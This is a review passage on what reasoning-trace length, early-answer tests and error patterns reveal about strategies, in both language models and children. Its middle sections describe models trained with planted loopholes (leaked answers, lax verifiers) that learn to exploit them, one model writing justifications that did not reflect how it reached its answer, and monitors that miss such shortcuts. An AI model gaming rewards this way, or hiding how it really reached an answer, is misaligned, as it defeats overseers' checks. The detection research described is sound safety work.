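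### Changing the effort setting

Correlations would be more convincing if researchers could change reasoning length and measure the effect. Hu and Wang tried this with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They gave the models six of de Varda's seven tasks, leaving out the ARC puzzles because these may depend more on visual than verbal reasoning. Reasoning length correlated with human solution time on every task at every setting, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.91.

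The average correlation hardly differed between settings. Hu and Wang tested for a difference with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. All three comparisons favored "no difference" over "some difference" by about 2.4 to 1, short of the 3 to 1 that researchers conventionally count as moderate evidence. Hu and Wang acknowledge that these results are inconclusive.

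The larger problem is that the settings changed reasoning length very little. For arithmetic, average length was almost the same at high and low effort, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, while training fixes how the model distributes tokens over problems. That may be true, but a stable correlation is unsurprising when reasoning length barely changed. The same weakness affects Vankov and colleagues' comparison of low, medium and high effort, though not their condition with no trace.

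Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful for studying strategies. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition with subtraction, sums without carrying with sums that need it, two numbers with three, and one-digit with two-digit numbers. They tested two models with two formats (digits and words) and three effort settings, and predicted longer traces for the harder problems in all 48 comparisons. This was true in 47. The exception was a tiny reversal for GPT-OSS-20B between one-digit and two-digit sums in words.

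Since the effort setting hardly affected arithmetic traces, the 48 cases are closer to 16 predictions tested three times. Some of the differences could also come from copying out the problem, because three numbers take more tokens to write than two. The carrying result is harder to explain by copying. People were reliably slower on sums that needed carrying when the numbers were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote reliably more on sums that needed carrying when the numbers were in digits, while the smaller model matched the human pattern less well.

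### Models that learn from other models' traces

Training affects reasoning length much more than the effort setting does. Developers often make small reasoning models by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate traces from a stronger "teacher". In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students distilled from R1, and the students' six ordinary counterparts.

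| Models | Average correlation with human times |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Six ordinary models | 0.53 |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 |

The students used about as many tokens as the teacher overall but distributed them differently across the problems. They were still more accurate than the ordinary models, averaging 90% against 86%. A model's accuracy can therefore improve even as its reasoning length becomes a worse predictor of which problems people find hard.

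Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to what they call a "Linear Inflation Law". The students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the ordinary models, and the researchers take this to mean that the students inflated their output by a constant factor regardless of complexity. But a constant factor can't explain the fall, because making every trace 2.44 times as long would leave the correlation unchanged. The students must also have changed which problems received long traces.

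The researchers also conclude that reinforcement learning produces the human-like pattern and that imitation destroys it. The first claim has weaker support than the second, because DeepSeek-V3 and the ordinary models already had correlations above 0.5, not far below R1's, and Arthur found no reliable difference between R1 and V3 on abductive problems.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, studied imitation in a setting where they could count the steps exactly. They trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 examples of finding paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example included a trace listing every operation performed by A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm. If the model had learned to carry out A\*, its trace for a new maze should contain about as many operations as the algorithm needs for that maze.

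On new mazes built by the same method as the training mazes, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and its trace lengths roughly followed the algorithm's. On mazes built by a different method, they no longer did. On grids without walls, which should be trivial to cross, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes wrote until it reached the 32,000-token limit. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training examples rather than on how much computation it requires.

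This is strong evidence about the maze model but weaker evidence about models trained with outcome rewards, because the maze model learned only by copying traces, as the distilled students did. On the open grids, where 95 of 100 attempts failed, length probably reflects how long the model continued after going wrong rather than how much reasoning a working strategy requires. Groen excluded children's wrong answers for a similar reason. Still, the study shows that a relationship between length and difficulty on familiar problems may not hold when the structure of the problems changes.

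### What length would have to show about strategy

A model that copied a leaked answer could still write a full justification afterward, and the justification would probably be longer for harder problems. Its reasoning length would then correlate with human solution times even though it used a shortcut. As with children's solution times, length can help identify a strategy only on problems where the candidate strategies need different numbers of steps.

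Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to n. A model might add them one at a time, use the formula n × (n + 1) ÷ 2, or copy an answer from the prompt. Adding one at a time takes n − 1 additions. Most of the work in the formula is multiplication, which one can measure by counting the pairs of nonzero digits to multiply.

| Strategy | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 1,000 | n = 987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
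| Adding one at a time (additions) | 9 | 19 | 999 | 986 |
| Formula (pairs of digits) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trace should get longer from 10 to 20 only if the model adds the numbers one at a time, and from 1,000 to 987 only if it uses the formula. If neither change affects the length, the model may be copying the answer, or it may be using the formula and multiplying without writing out the working. Only copying is a shortcut, but short traces alone would not distinguish between the two.

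The comparison has to stay within one model, because models differ in how they divide text into tokens and how much they write per step. It also has to examine many attempts at each problem individually. If a model uses the formula on 30 of 50 attempts and adds the terms one at a time on the other 20, its reasoning lengths for n = 20 should form two clusters, and only the longer cluster should move when n changes from 10 to 20. An average over all 50 attempts would hide this, as averages over children hid the mixture of strategies behind the min model. To estimate the tokens per step, the researcher could instruct the model to use each strategy in turn, as in the choice/no-choice method, though the model might write differently under instruction.

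Researchers need to analyze correct and incorrect attempts separately. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) used de Varda's data to compare attempts at the same ARC puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, perhaps because people often gave up early on puzzles they couldn't solve. Models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones, and the failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", even after Wang controlled for length. A long trace may therefore indicate a strategy with many steps or an attempt that has gone wrong. Correct traces can also contain repeated checking, so researchers would ideally count only the tokens written before the model settled on its answer. Early-answer tests try to identify that point.

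None of these studies has compared the step counts of rival strategies within one model, attempt by attempt. De Varda's published data contain only one answer per model and problem, as Wang points out, so they can't show whether a model switches strategies between attempts. Arthur collected 25 answers per problem from two models and 10 from a third, but averaged them, which suited his question about human difficulty. Hu and Wang's carrying result fits column addition, where each carry is an extra step, but they compared the traces only with human times, not with predictions based on other methods of addition. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts reasoning length for a measure of the work each problem requires, in order to measure wordiness.

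Palod and colleagues came closest, because they knew exactly how many steps A\* needed for every maze. Where the trace lengths stopped following those step counts, the model was probably not carrying out A\* correctly. But they had no step counts for a second strategy, so they could not tell from the lengths what the model was doing instead.

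## Testing when the model's answer was settled

The early-answer test estimates how much of its trace a model needed to find its answer, which the trace's length doesn't show. An experimenter cuts the trace short at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. If the model can already give its final answer after the first few sentences, it probably did not need the rest of the trace to find it. The experimenter can return to exactly the same point as often as necessary, which isn't possible when interrupting a person in the middle of a sum.

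In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues used early answers to study faithfulness, checking whether a shortened trace led to the same answer as the full one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to look for shortcuts in individual answers. Its method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), assumes that exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the problem, so a model that takes the shortcut should be able to earn the reward with only a small part of its trace.

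### How TRACE works

The experimenter cuts a complete trace at several percentages of its length. At each cut, the experimenter inserts the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, which forces the model to answer from what it has written so far. For a mathematics problem, the model gives five answers at each cut, and the experimenter records the share that earn the reward. For a programming problem, the model writes one program at each cut, and the experimenter usually records the share of tests that the program passes. The experimenter uses the same verifier as in training, including its faults, because the aim is to find how early the model can earn the reward, whether or not its answer is right.

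The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept:

TRACE score = ∫ R(p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 1

where p is the share of the trace that the model can use and R(p) is the average reward for answers forced at that point. With a limited number of cuts, one can approximate the area by multiplying the distance between neighboring cuts by the average of their two rewards, and adding up the results.

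Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 987, and the prompt starts with the correct answer, 487,578, presented as a problem number. Two hypothetical traces both work through the formula n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 and end with the right answer, but only one comes from a model that needed the working to find the answer.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
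| Average reward, shortcut | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average reward, derivation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Shortcut: 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 0.90

Derivation: 0.25 × (0.0 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9) = 0.375

In the derivation, the reward rises sharply between the 50% and 75% cuts because by the 75% cut the model has written that 987 × 988 is 975,156 and only has to halve it.

Wang and colleagues decide which scores are suspicious by comparing them with the same model's average score before reinforcement learning. If that average were 0.45, they would classify the first trace as a shortcut and the second as a derivation. They argue that this average reflects normal effort on the easiest problems, so a trained model that needs less of its trace on harder problems is probably exploiting a shortcut.

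The starting model's average score is a crude threshold, since some ordinary answers will always score above it. It works well only if ordinary training doesn't push scores up. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the scores of models trained without a loophole stayed flat under the main training algorithm and fell under GRPO. The threshold is also less sensitive if the starting model already exploits the loophole, because its average will be too high. Wang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on a small set of examples that researchers believe are free of loopholes.

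### Results on planted loopholes

The researchers trained models with at most 14 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, they either put the correct answer before the question, disguised as a problem number, or changed the verifier to accept any negative number. In programming, they either included a correct solution and told the model not to use it, or changed the verifier to accept any program containing the word "else". They also trained comparison models without the loopholes.

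Answers were labeled by cue removal. An answer was labeled a shortcut if it was correct with the leaked number but wrong when a false number replaced it. For the faulty verifiers, the same answer was checked again with the fault repaired.

They compared TRACE with a monitor, a separate language model that reads the trace and judges whether it shows cheating. Their measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

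where precision is the share of flagged answers that really are shortcuts, and recall is the share of shortcuts that the method flags. In one comparison, they took a model trained with leaked answers and tried to pick out its shortcuts. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0, while a monitor with 72 billion parameters leveled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the training problems contained a leaked answer.

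These comparisons slightly favor TRACE because the answers counted as honest included correct answers to prompts with no leaked number, so a method could do well partly by recognizing which prompts contained one. In another comparison, models trained with and without the loophole received the same prompts, and TRACE still outperformed the monitor. This is good evidence that TRACE can tell the two kinds of model apart, but weaker evidence that it can tell copied answers from calculated ones when a single model produces both.

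For such a model, the interruption may cause the copying. If the model would normally multiply but has to answer before it can start, it may use the number in the prompt because nothing else is available. A correct early answer then shows that the model *could* have copied, but not that it did so when it had time to reason. The labels have a related weakness, because replacing the leaked number means asking the model to solve the problem again.

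Trace length did not help detect the shortcut. During training, it changed similarly in models with and without the loophole, but TRACE score rose sharply only in models with the loophole. In one trace, the model wrote plausible working that did not support its answer. In the problem, a horse moves like a chess knight, earns two carrots for landing on a black square and loses one for every move. The prompt began with "0", which is the correct answer because half of the moves land on black squares. The model calculated that the horse would finish with 2 carrots, questioned whether the route was possible, and then answered 0.

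TRACE can also detect a shortcut when the model has not settled on one particular answer. With the verifier that accepted negative numbers, a model might work out that the answer was 22 and then submit −22, or try several numbers and submit −1. When its reasoning was cut off early, it gave various negative numbers, all of which earned the reward. A test that only compared the early and final answers could miss the shortcut.

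Wang and colleagues also used TRACE to look for a loophole automatically. They sorted answers into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model identified the problem numbers, but its instructions had stated that cheating cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question, which revealed most of what it was supposed to discover. The result still suggests that TRACE sorted the answers well, because the same comparison failed when the groups were based on the monitor's judgments.

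Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) later found weaker results for TRACE in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, which shares an author with the first study. They compared TRACE with their own method, which groups traces by how the model's parameters would have to change to make each trace more likely. They focused on the period when models were starting to use the loophole but did not yet depend on it. On programming and logic problems, TRACE's F1 score was about 0.6, while theirs was around 0.8. Early in mathematics training, TRACE scored at most 0.53.

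They also used each method to choose correct answers for further training. In programming, the model trained on answers chosen with TRACE solved 15.4% of problems without relying on the loophole, compared with 15.9% when answers were chosen at random and 19.6% before this extra training. In mathematics, TRACE did better than random choice, with 35.0% compared with 32.0%. Wang, Pham and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but their results are believable because the original mathematics evaluation began only once the model was earning more reward than its honest counterpart. TRACE seems considerably less reliable before that point, which is when developers would most like to detect a shortcut.

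### Measuring commitment instead of reward

TRACE needs a verifier and repeated answers at every cut, which makes it slow. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed a faster alternative, ConfLens, which measures the model's confidence after each step of its reasoning and takes the area under the resulting curve. High confidence from the start suggests that the model chose its answer early and wrote the rest of the trace to justify it.

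ConfLens can use various measures of confidence. The researchers' own measure, the Distributional Answer Commitment Score (DACS), relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After each step, the experimenter inserts the marker that begins the answer and calculates

C = Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i as the first token of the answer, and the sum covers the model's whole vocabulary. This is the negative of entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the model is certain of the next token, C is 0. If it gives one digit a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, C is about −0.54. If all ten digits are equally likely, C is about −2.30. The experimenter needs neither the correct answer nor repeated samples.

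Zhang and colleagues tested ConfLens with three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a prompt stated that "a Stanford professor" thought the answer was a certain number, which was correct. In the second, they trained models on prompts that included the correct answer without comment; in mathematics, it appeared as the question's index. In the third, they trained models with a faulty verifier, which accepted any multiple of 5 in mathematics and any answer containing a "2" in code problems.

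The reported results are AUROC values. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks shortcuts above other answers. It is a different area from the one in TRACE. To calculate it, one pairs each shortcut with each answer that isn't a shortcut and averages over the pairs, counting a pair as 1 if the shortcut has the higher score, one half if the scores are equal, and 0 otherwise. If two shortcuts score 0.9 and 0.5 and two derivations score 0.6 and 0.4, the shortcut scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give about 0.5, and a value near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly backward.

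The table gives the AUROC of each confidence measure for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with mathematics first and code second.

| Measure of confidence | Professor's hint | Leaked answer | Faulty verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 / 0.630 | 0.947 / 0.749 | 0.100 / 0.307 |
| Agreement among eight sampled answers | 0.702 / 0.623 | 0.923 / 0.716 | 0.941 / 0.743 |
| Model's probability that it will pass | 0.283 / 0.135 | 0.437 / 0.261 | 0.467 / 0.572 |
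| Model's own rating from 0 to 100 | 0.763 / 0.330 | 0.406 / 0.588 | 0.475 / 0.540 |
| DACS | 0.784 / 0.637 | 0.874 / 0.774 | 0.904 / 0.773 |

In mathematics, the probability of the correct answer was the best measure when the prompt leaked that answer, with an AUROC of 0.947. With the faulty verifier, its AUROC fell to 0.100, because the shortcut led to a wrong answer, such as 15 instead of 16, and a model that took it gave the correct answer a low probability. Reversing the ranking would give 0.900, but that requires knowing what kind of shortcut to expect. The reversal is also partly a result of the labels, because every shortcut in this condition had a wrong final answer and every other answer was right.

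Asking the model about its confidence worked poorly. In most conditions, models were less confident about traces that used a shortcut, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as deliberate underperformance. A simpler explanation is that the models may have judged these traces correctly, since the questions asked whether the reasoning so far would lead to an answer that passed a strict verifier, and many shortcut traces contain bad reasoning.

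DACS took less than a tenth as long as TRACE and was the only fast measure that did reasonably well in all three conditions. On average, it was more accurate than TRACE on code, but TRACE had the higher AUROC for leaked answers in mathematics in all three models tested. A few of the numbers may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues give both 0.904 and 0.928 for DACS with the faulty mathematics verifier, and their mathematics results for TRACE are identical to those for agreement among sampled answers, although the two are calculated differently. They also chose the thresholds for their F1 scores using labeled examples of each shortcut, which a developer facing an unknown loophole would not have.

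DACS has two further weaknesses as a measure of when an answer was settled. First, a model can be sure of the answer's first token without knowing the rest. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 987, they need only a rough estimate to be sure that the first token is 4. Second, DACS doesn't check that the early answer is the same as the final one, so a model that is confidently wrong at first and then corrects itself through sound reasoning could receive a high score.

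### Early answers that don't come from shortcuts

A model's answer may be settled before it begins to write. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, gave DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B two sets of multiple-choice questions and made them answer at points throughout their reasoning traces. On a broad test of general knowledge, early answers were highly accurate. On graduate-level science questions, which need more steps, accuracy began near chance and rose gradually. When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", a classifier applied to its internal activity predicted its answer with over 90% confidence from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. Much of that trace was unnecessary, but recall is a sound way to answer a factual question.

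Models can also calculate without writing out their steps, as Vankov and colleagues' no-trace condition suggests. To measure how often this might happen, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models to answer before the trace and after every sentence of it, then counted the cases in which the answer never changed.

| Type of question | Qwen3 models | GPT-OSS-20B |
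|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 50–56% |
| Numerical answer | 18–31% | 8–10% |
| Choosing a software tool | 96–99% | 87–93% |

These shares include wrong answers, and a model can guess one of four options and stick to it, so they do not measure how many problems the models solved without a reasoning trace. Still, early answers are too common to be strong evidence of a shortcut, especially when there are few possible answers. Wang, Joshi and colleagues accept this limit and recommend TRACE for problems that a model can solve only by reasoning at length.

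Their mathematics experiments probably met that condition. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that two small Qwen2.5 models, when made to answer after one step of reasoning, got fewer than 5% of the grade-school mathematics problems that they eventually answered correctly. More capable models may settle on an answer earlier. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models distilled from it and found that the largest model's answer was predictable earliest, while predictions of the smallest model's answer started near chance. As models improve, they will probably solve more problems without written steps, so a threshold that works for a model with 3 billion parameters may flag many sound answers.

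Long traces raise the TRACE score for another reason, which Wang, Joshi and colleagues call overthinking. Suppose a model works out an answer in 300 tokens and writes 100 more to present it. If forced answers fail before token 300 and succeed afterward, the score is 1 − 300/400, or 0.25. If the model then learns to check its work for 1,200 more tokens, the score rises to 1 − 300/1,600, or about 0.81, even though it derives the answer the same way. The researchers suggest measuring this inflation on clean problems and adjusting the threshold.

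The number of tokens before the model settled on its answer is more useful for identifying strategies, and it is 300 in both cases. Datta and colleagues' method estimates this number by finding the last point at which the forced answer changes. The estimate is noisy, however. On numerical questions, the Qwen3 models briefly switched to another answer and back three to five times per trace on average, so Datta and colleagues also tried counting a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. For the largest Qwen3 model, this raised the share of the trace after the last change from about 51% to 70%.

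A wrong early answer is also inconclusive. Boppana and colleagues found that their classifiers could sometimes predict a model's final answer at an earlier point in the trace than the model would give it when interrupted, perhaps because models don't normally stop mid-trace. The early-answer test can therefore show that an answer was available by a certain point, but not that it was unavailable.

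The experimenter can distinguish copying from recall or silent calculation by combining the test with cue removal, replacing the leaked number with a false one and forcing the model to answer before it reasons. If the model still answers correctly, it can probably recall or calculate the answer without the leaked number.

### Shortcuts that the test can miss

TRACE depends on the shortcut being easier than the intended solution. Wang, Joshi and colleagues made the leaked answer harder to use by replacing it with a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. Models took longer to learn this shortcut but eventually earned nearly the full reward. A model that has to work through a complicated hint may be unable to answer early, so its TRACE score could look normal. The monitor may do better here, because models tended to write out the calculation. Some other shortcuts need more reasoning the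 harder the model tries to exploit them, and an early-answer test could miss those too.

Some responses have no trace to cut. When trained with the verifier that accepted any program containing "else", the smallest Qwen2.5 model learned to skip its reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out of that comparison. A developer would notice the missing traces, but couldn't tell from their absence alone whether the model was cheating or had learned to write programs directly.

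The TRACE and ConfLens experiments also used only a few simple planted loopholes, whereas *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) lists 54 categories of reward hacking in programming alone. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect real loopholes to be subtler than the ones they planted. Multiple-choice questions contain one natural loophole, since a model can earn rewards by guessing and then write an argument for its guess. TRACE scored about 0.6 when Wang, Pham and colleagues tested it on a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

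Shortcuts may also be much rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 programming attempts by Qwen3-8B, or about 36, when the prompt did not encourage them. A test that detects 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of other attempts would catch about 32 of the 36 but also flag about 396 attempts without shortcuts, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct. Models that have trained for a long time with a loophole may use it far more often, and a much larger share of the same test's warnings would then be correct.

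Jiang and colleagues evaluate their detector, which uses a model's internal activity, by comparing shortcuts only with other attempts at the same problem. This would be especially valuable for early-answer tests, because honest attempts at easy problems also reach an answer early. A test that compares attempts across different problems may therefore appear to detect shortcuts when it is partly detecting easy problems.

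## Error patterns and the balance scale

Errors can reveal what kind of work went into an answer, whereas solution times, reasoning length and early answers concern how much. Siegler built his rule assessment method on this idea in papers published in 1976 and 1981. The researcher lists the rules that children might follow, chooses problems on which those rules predict different answers, and looks for the rule that best matches each child's pattern of right and wrong answers. The children don't have to be timed or explain their answers. Siegler's rules are strategies, but the method assumes that a child follows the same rule throughout a test, so it assigns a strategy to the whole set of answers and not to each one.

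### The task and the four rules

Siegler used a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had described in 1958. A beam rests on a central support, the fulcrum, and has evenly spaced pegs on both sides. The experimenter puts equal-sized weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child predicts whether the beam would tip left, tip right or balance if it could move. The right answer depends on the torque on each side:

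torque = number of weights × distance from the fulcrum

where the distance is counted in pegs. The side with the greater torque goes down, and equal torques balance.

As Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, recount, Siegler interviewed children about their methods before he designed the test. He proposed four rules:

- Rule I: compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance. If the numbers are equal, say that the beam will balance.
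- Rule II: compare the numbers of weights, and compare the distances only if the numbers are equal.
- Rule III: always consider both weight and distance, but guess when they favor different sides.
- Rule IV: calculate the two torques and compare them.

He also sorted the problems into six types. In the three conflict types, one side has more weights and the other has its weights farther from the center. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts, taken from *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development* (Schmidt and Ling, 1996). Guessing among the three possible answers gives 33%.

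| Problem type | What differs between the sides | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | Number of weights | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | Distance | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | Both; the side with more weights goes down | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | Both; the side with the greater distance goes down | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
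| Conflict-balance | Both; the beam balances | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

In one conflict-distance problem, there are three weights on the second peg on the left and two weights on the fourth peg on the right. A child using Rule I says the left side will go down because it has more weights. A child using Rule II also says left, because the rule ignores distance when the numbers of weights differ. A child using Rule III notices that the left has more weights but the right has its weights farther out, and guesses. A child using Rule IV calculates 3 × 2 = 6 for the left and 2 × 4 = 8 for the right, and correctly says right. An answer of "left" is evidence against Rule IV but doesn't distinguish between Rules I and II. To tell those two apart, the researcher needs a distance problem, on which a child using Rule I will wrongly say "balance".

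### Why the total score can mislead

Now suppose the right side has just one weight, on the fifth peg. The torques are 6 and 5, so the left side goes down. A child using Rule I answers correctly without considering distance, while a child using Rule III, who knows that distance matters, has only a one in three chance of being right. Children who progress through the rules in order should therefore get worse at conflict-weight problems before they get better, with predicted scores of 100%, 100%, 33% and 100%. Schmidt and Ling call this U-shaped development.

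Total scores can hide such differences. On a test with four problems of each type, Rule I earns 12 points out of 24 and Rule II earns 16. Rule III also earns 16 on average, 12 from the simple problems and four from guessing on the conflict problems. The totals therefore don't distinguish Rule II from Rule III, although the two rules fail on different problems. A different mix of problems can also reverse the order of Rules I and III. On a test with only conflict-weight problems, Rule I would earn full marks and Rule III would average a third of them.

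Real data contain similar cases. *Inquiry-Based Learning and Conceptual Change in Balance Beam Understanding* sorted children by answer pattern and found two groups with almost the same overall accuracy, 61.9% and 60.5%. One group's answers matched a known strategy, while the other's matched none of the strategies the researchers had proposed.

### How well children fitted the rules

In his 1981 study, Siegler gave children and young adults 24 problems, four of each type, without telling them whether they were right. McClelland and Jenkins (1991) report in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* that about 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules. Children of up to about six or seven typically ignored distance, as Rule I predicts, and college students typically used Rule III or IV. McClelland and Jenkins define a match in two slightly different ways, as fewer than four departures from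 a rule's predictions and as agreement on 83% of the problems (20 of 24).

Rules I, II and IV predict a definite answer to every problem, so a match with one of them is very unlikely to be luck, even under the looser criterion. A child who guessed throughout would agree with Rule I on 20 or more of the 24 problems less than once in a million tests.

Rule III is much easier to match, because it predicts no particular answers for half of the problems. *Using Artificial Neural Networks to Model Siegler's Balancing Task* describes one version of the scoring, used on computer models, that required at least 10 correct answers on the 12 simple problems and fewer than 10 on the 12 conflict problems. Many ways of handling the conflict problems would meet that standard, so the "Rule III" group may include children whose method the researcher hasn't identified.

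Some of these children may be using the addition rule, which means adding the number of weights to the distance on each side and choosing the side with the larger sum. With three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the sums are 5 and 6, and the child correctly predicts that the right side will go down. With three weights on the second peg on the left and one on the fifth peg on the right, the sums are again 5 and 6, but the left side goes down. Rules I, II and IV all give the correct answer to this second problem, which makes it a good test for addition. If a test contained only conflict problems that addition can solve, a child who adds would get every answer right and look like a child using Rule IV. Addition would then be a shortcut, since it would succeed only because of which problems were on the test.

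Jansen and colleagues describe another method, the "buggy rule". The child imagines moving the larger pile outward one peg at a time, taking away one weight at each move, until the two sides have equal weights or equal distances. Each move adds one to the distance and subtracts one from the weights, so their sum never changes, and the buggy rule always gives the same answer as addition. No pattern of errors could therefore show which of the two methods a child is using. A researcher would need other evidence, such as solution times, which should be longer when the buggy rule requires more moves.

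Adults who don't know the torque rule also use various methods. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well asked 22 university students to work out the rule from a series of problems and to explain each prediction. All of them realized early that both weight and distance mattered. Before they found the rule, they compared new problems with ones they had already seen, estimated distances roughly, and tried numerical rules that worked only in some cases. Rule assessment would have been hard to apply to these students, because it can identify only the rules that the researcher has listed.

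### Estimating the groups from the answers

Latent class analysis replaces the fixed list of rules and the cut-off with groups that a statistical program estimates from the data. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, give the standard model, which one can write as

P(r) = Σ P(c) × P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c) × …

where r is a complete pattern of answers, P(c) is the share of children in class c, and P(r₁ | c) is the probability that a child in that class gives answer r₁ to the first problem. The sum covers all the classes. The multiplication assumes that, within a class, a child's answer to one problem gives no further information about the answer to another.

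Suppose 60% of children belong to a class that gets each distance problem right with probability 0.1, and the other 40% to a class that gets each one right with probability 0.9. A child gets two distance problems wrong and then one right.

Lower-scoring class: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0486

Higher-scoring class: 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0036

The model predicts that 5.2% of all children will answer this way. A child who does has a 93% chance of belonging to the lower-scoring class, so the one correct answer looks like a slip.

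The program searches for the class sizes and probabilities that make the observed answer patterns most likely. The researcher tries different numbers of classes and compares them with a measure that rewards a close fit but penalizes extra parameters. The researcher examines each class only afterward, to decide whether its answers resemble a rule. The method can therefore reveal rules that nobody had listed, and it estimates how often children slip instead of setting an allowance for slips in advance.

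Jansen and van der Maas (2002), in *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task*, applied it to the answers of 805 people aged 5 to 19. They concluded that children use rules and that these differ with age, but that some children use them inconsistently. They found most of Siegler's rules and also what they called compensation, which covers both addition and the buggy rule and was among the most common methods from age 11. Some children expected the side with the weights closer to the fulcrum to go down. Boom, Hoijtink and Kunnen had also argued for rules beyond Siegler's four in "Rules in the balance" (2001).

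Hofman and colleagues later reanalyzed the answers of 779 of these children and found nine classes. Six resembled Rule I, Rule II, Rule IV, addition, the belief that the closer weights go down, and a preference for distance over weight. The other three had no clear interpretation. Children assigned to the Rule I class had an average probability of 0.95 of belonging there, compared with 0.65 to 0.77 for the other five interpretable classes. The evidence for Rule I is therefore strong, but a child assigned to some of the other classes has about a one in three chance of belonging to a different one.

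The researcher's choices in applying the method can also change the result. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), reexamined an experiment in which children took a short test before and after a series of other balance problems. The original analysis estimated separate classes for the two tests and found that the share of children using Rule II fell from 39% to 32%, although scores had improved. When Schapiro and McClelland used the same classes for both tests, the share rose from 39% to 50% with one set of classes and from 24% to 32% with the other.

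### Rule-like answers without rules

A more basic objection is that latent class analysis assumes there are separate groups to find. James McClelland, a psychologist who helped develop neural network models of thinking, has argued since the 1980s that children's knowledge of balance may be a matter of degree. McClelland and Jenkins describe his small network, which received the number of weights and the distance on each side and learned by adjusting its connection strengths after seeing correct answers. It had no instruction to compare weights before distances. Yet after an initial period, its answers met Siegler's criteria for one of the four rules on 85% of tests, close to the 90% for children.

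Meeting the criteria is therefore weak evidence that a child follows the steps of a rule. But the network doesn't show that children lack rules, and its performance depended on two assumptions that McClelland and Jenkins call crucial. Problems with equal distances appeared in training five or ten times as often as other problems, and the network processed weight and distance separately until a late stage. The network also reached Rule IV only intermittently.

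A formula that Hofman and colleagues use to represent graded knowledge makes the objection easier to see:

score = α × (difference in weights) + (1 − α) × (difference in distances)

Both differences are left minus right, and α is the importance the child gives to weight. The child says "left" if the score is above a threshold, "right" if it is below the negative of that threshold, and "balance" otherwise. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the scale has five pegs on each side.

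| Importance of distance (1 − α) | Answers to distance problems | Answers to conflict problems | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Always "balance" | Always the side with more weights | Rule I |
| 0.02 | Correct if the distances differ by three or four pegs, otherwise "balance" | Always the side with more weights | Between Rules I and II |
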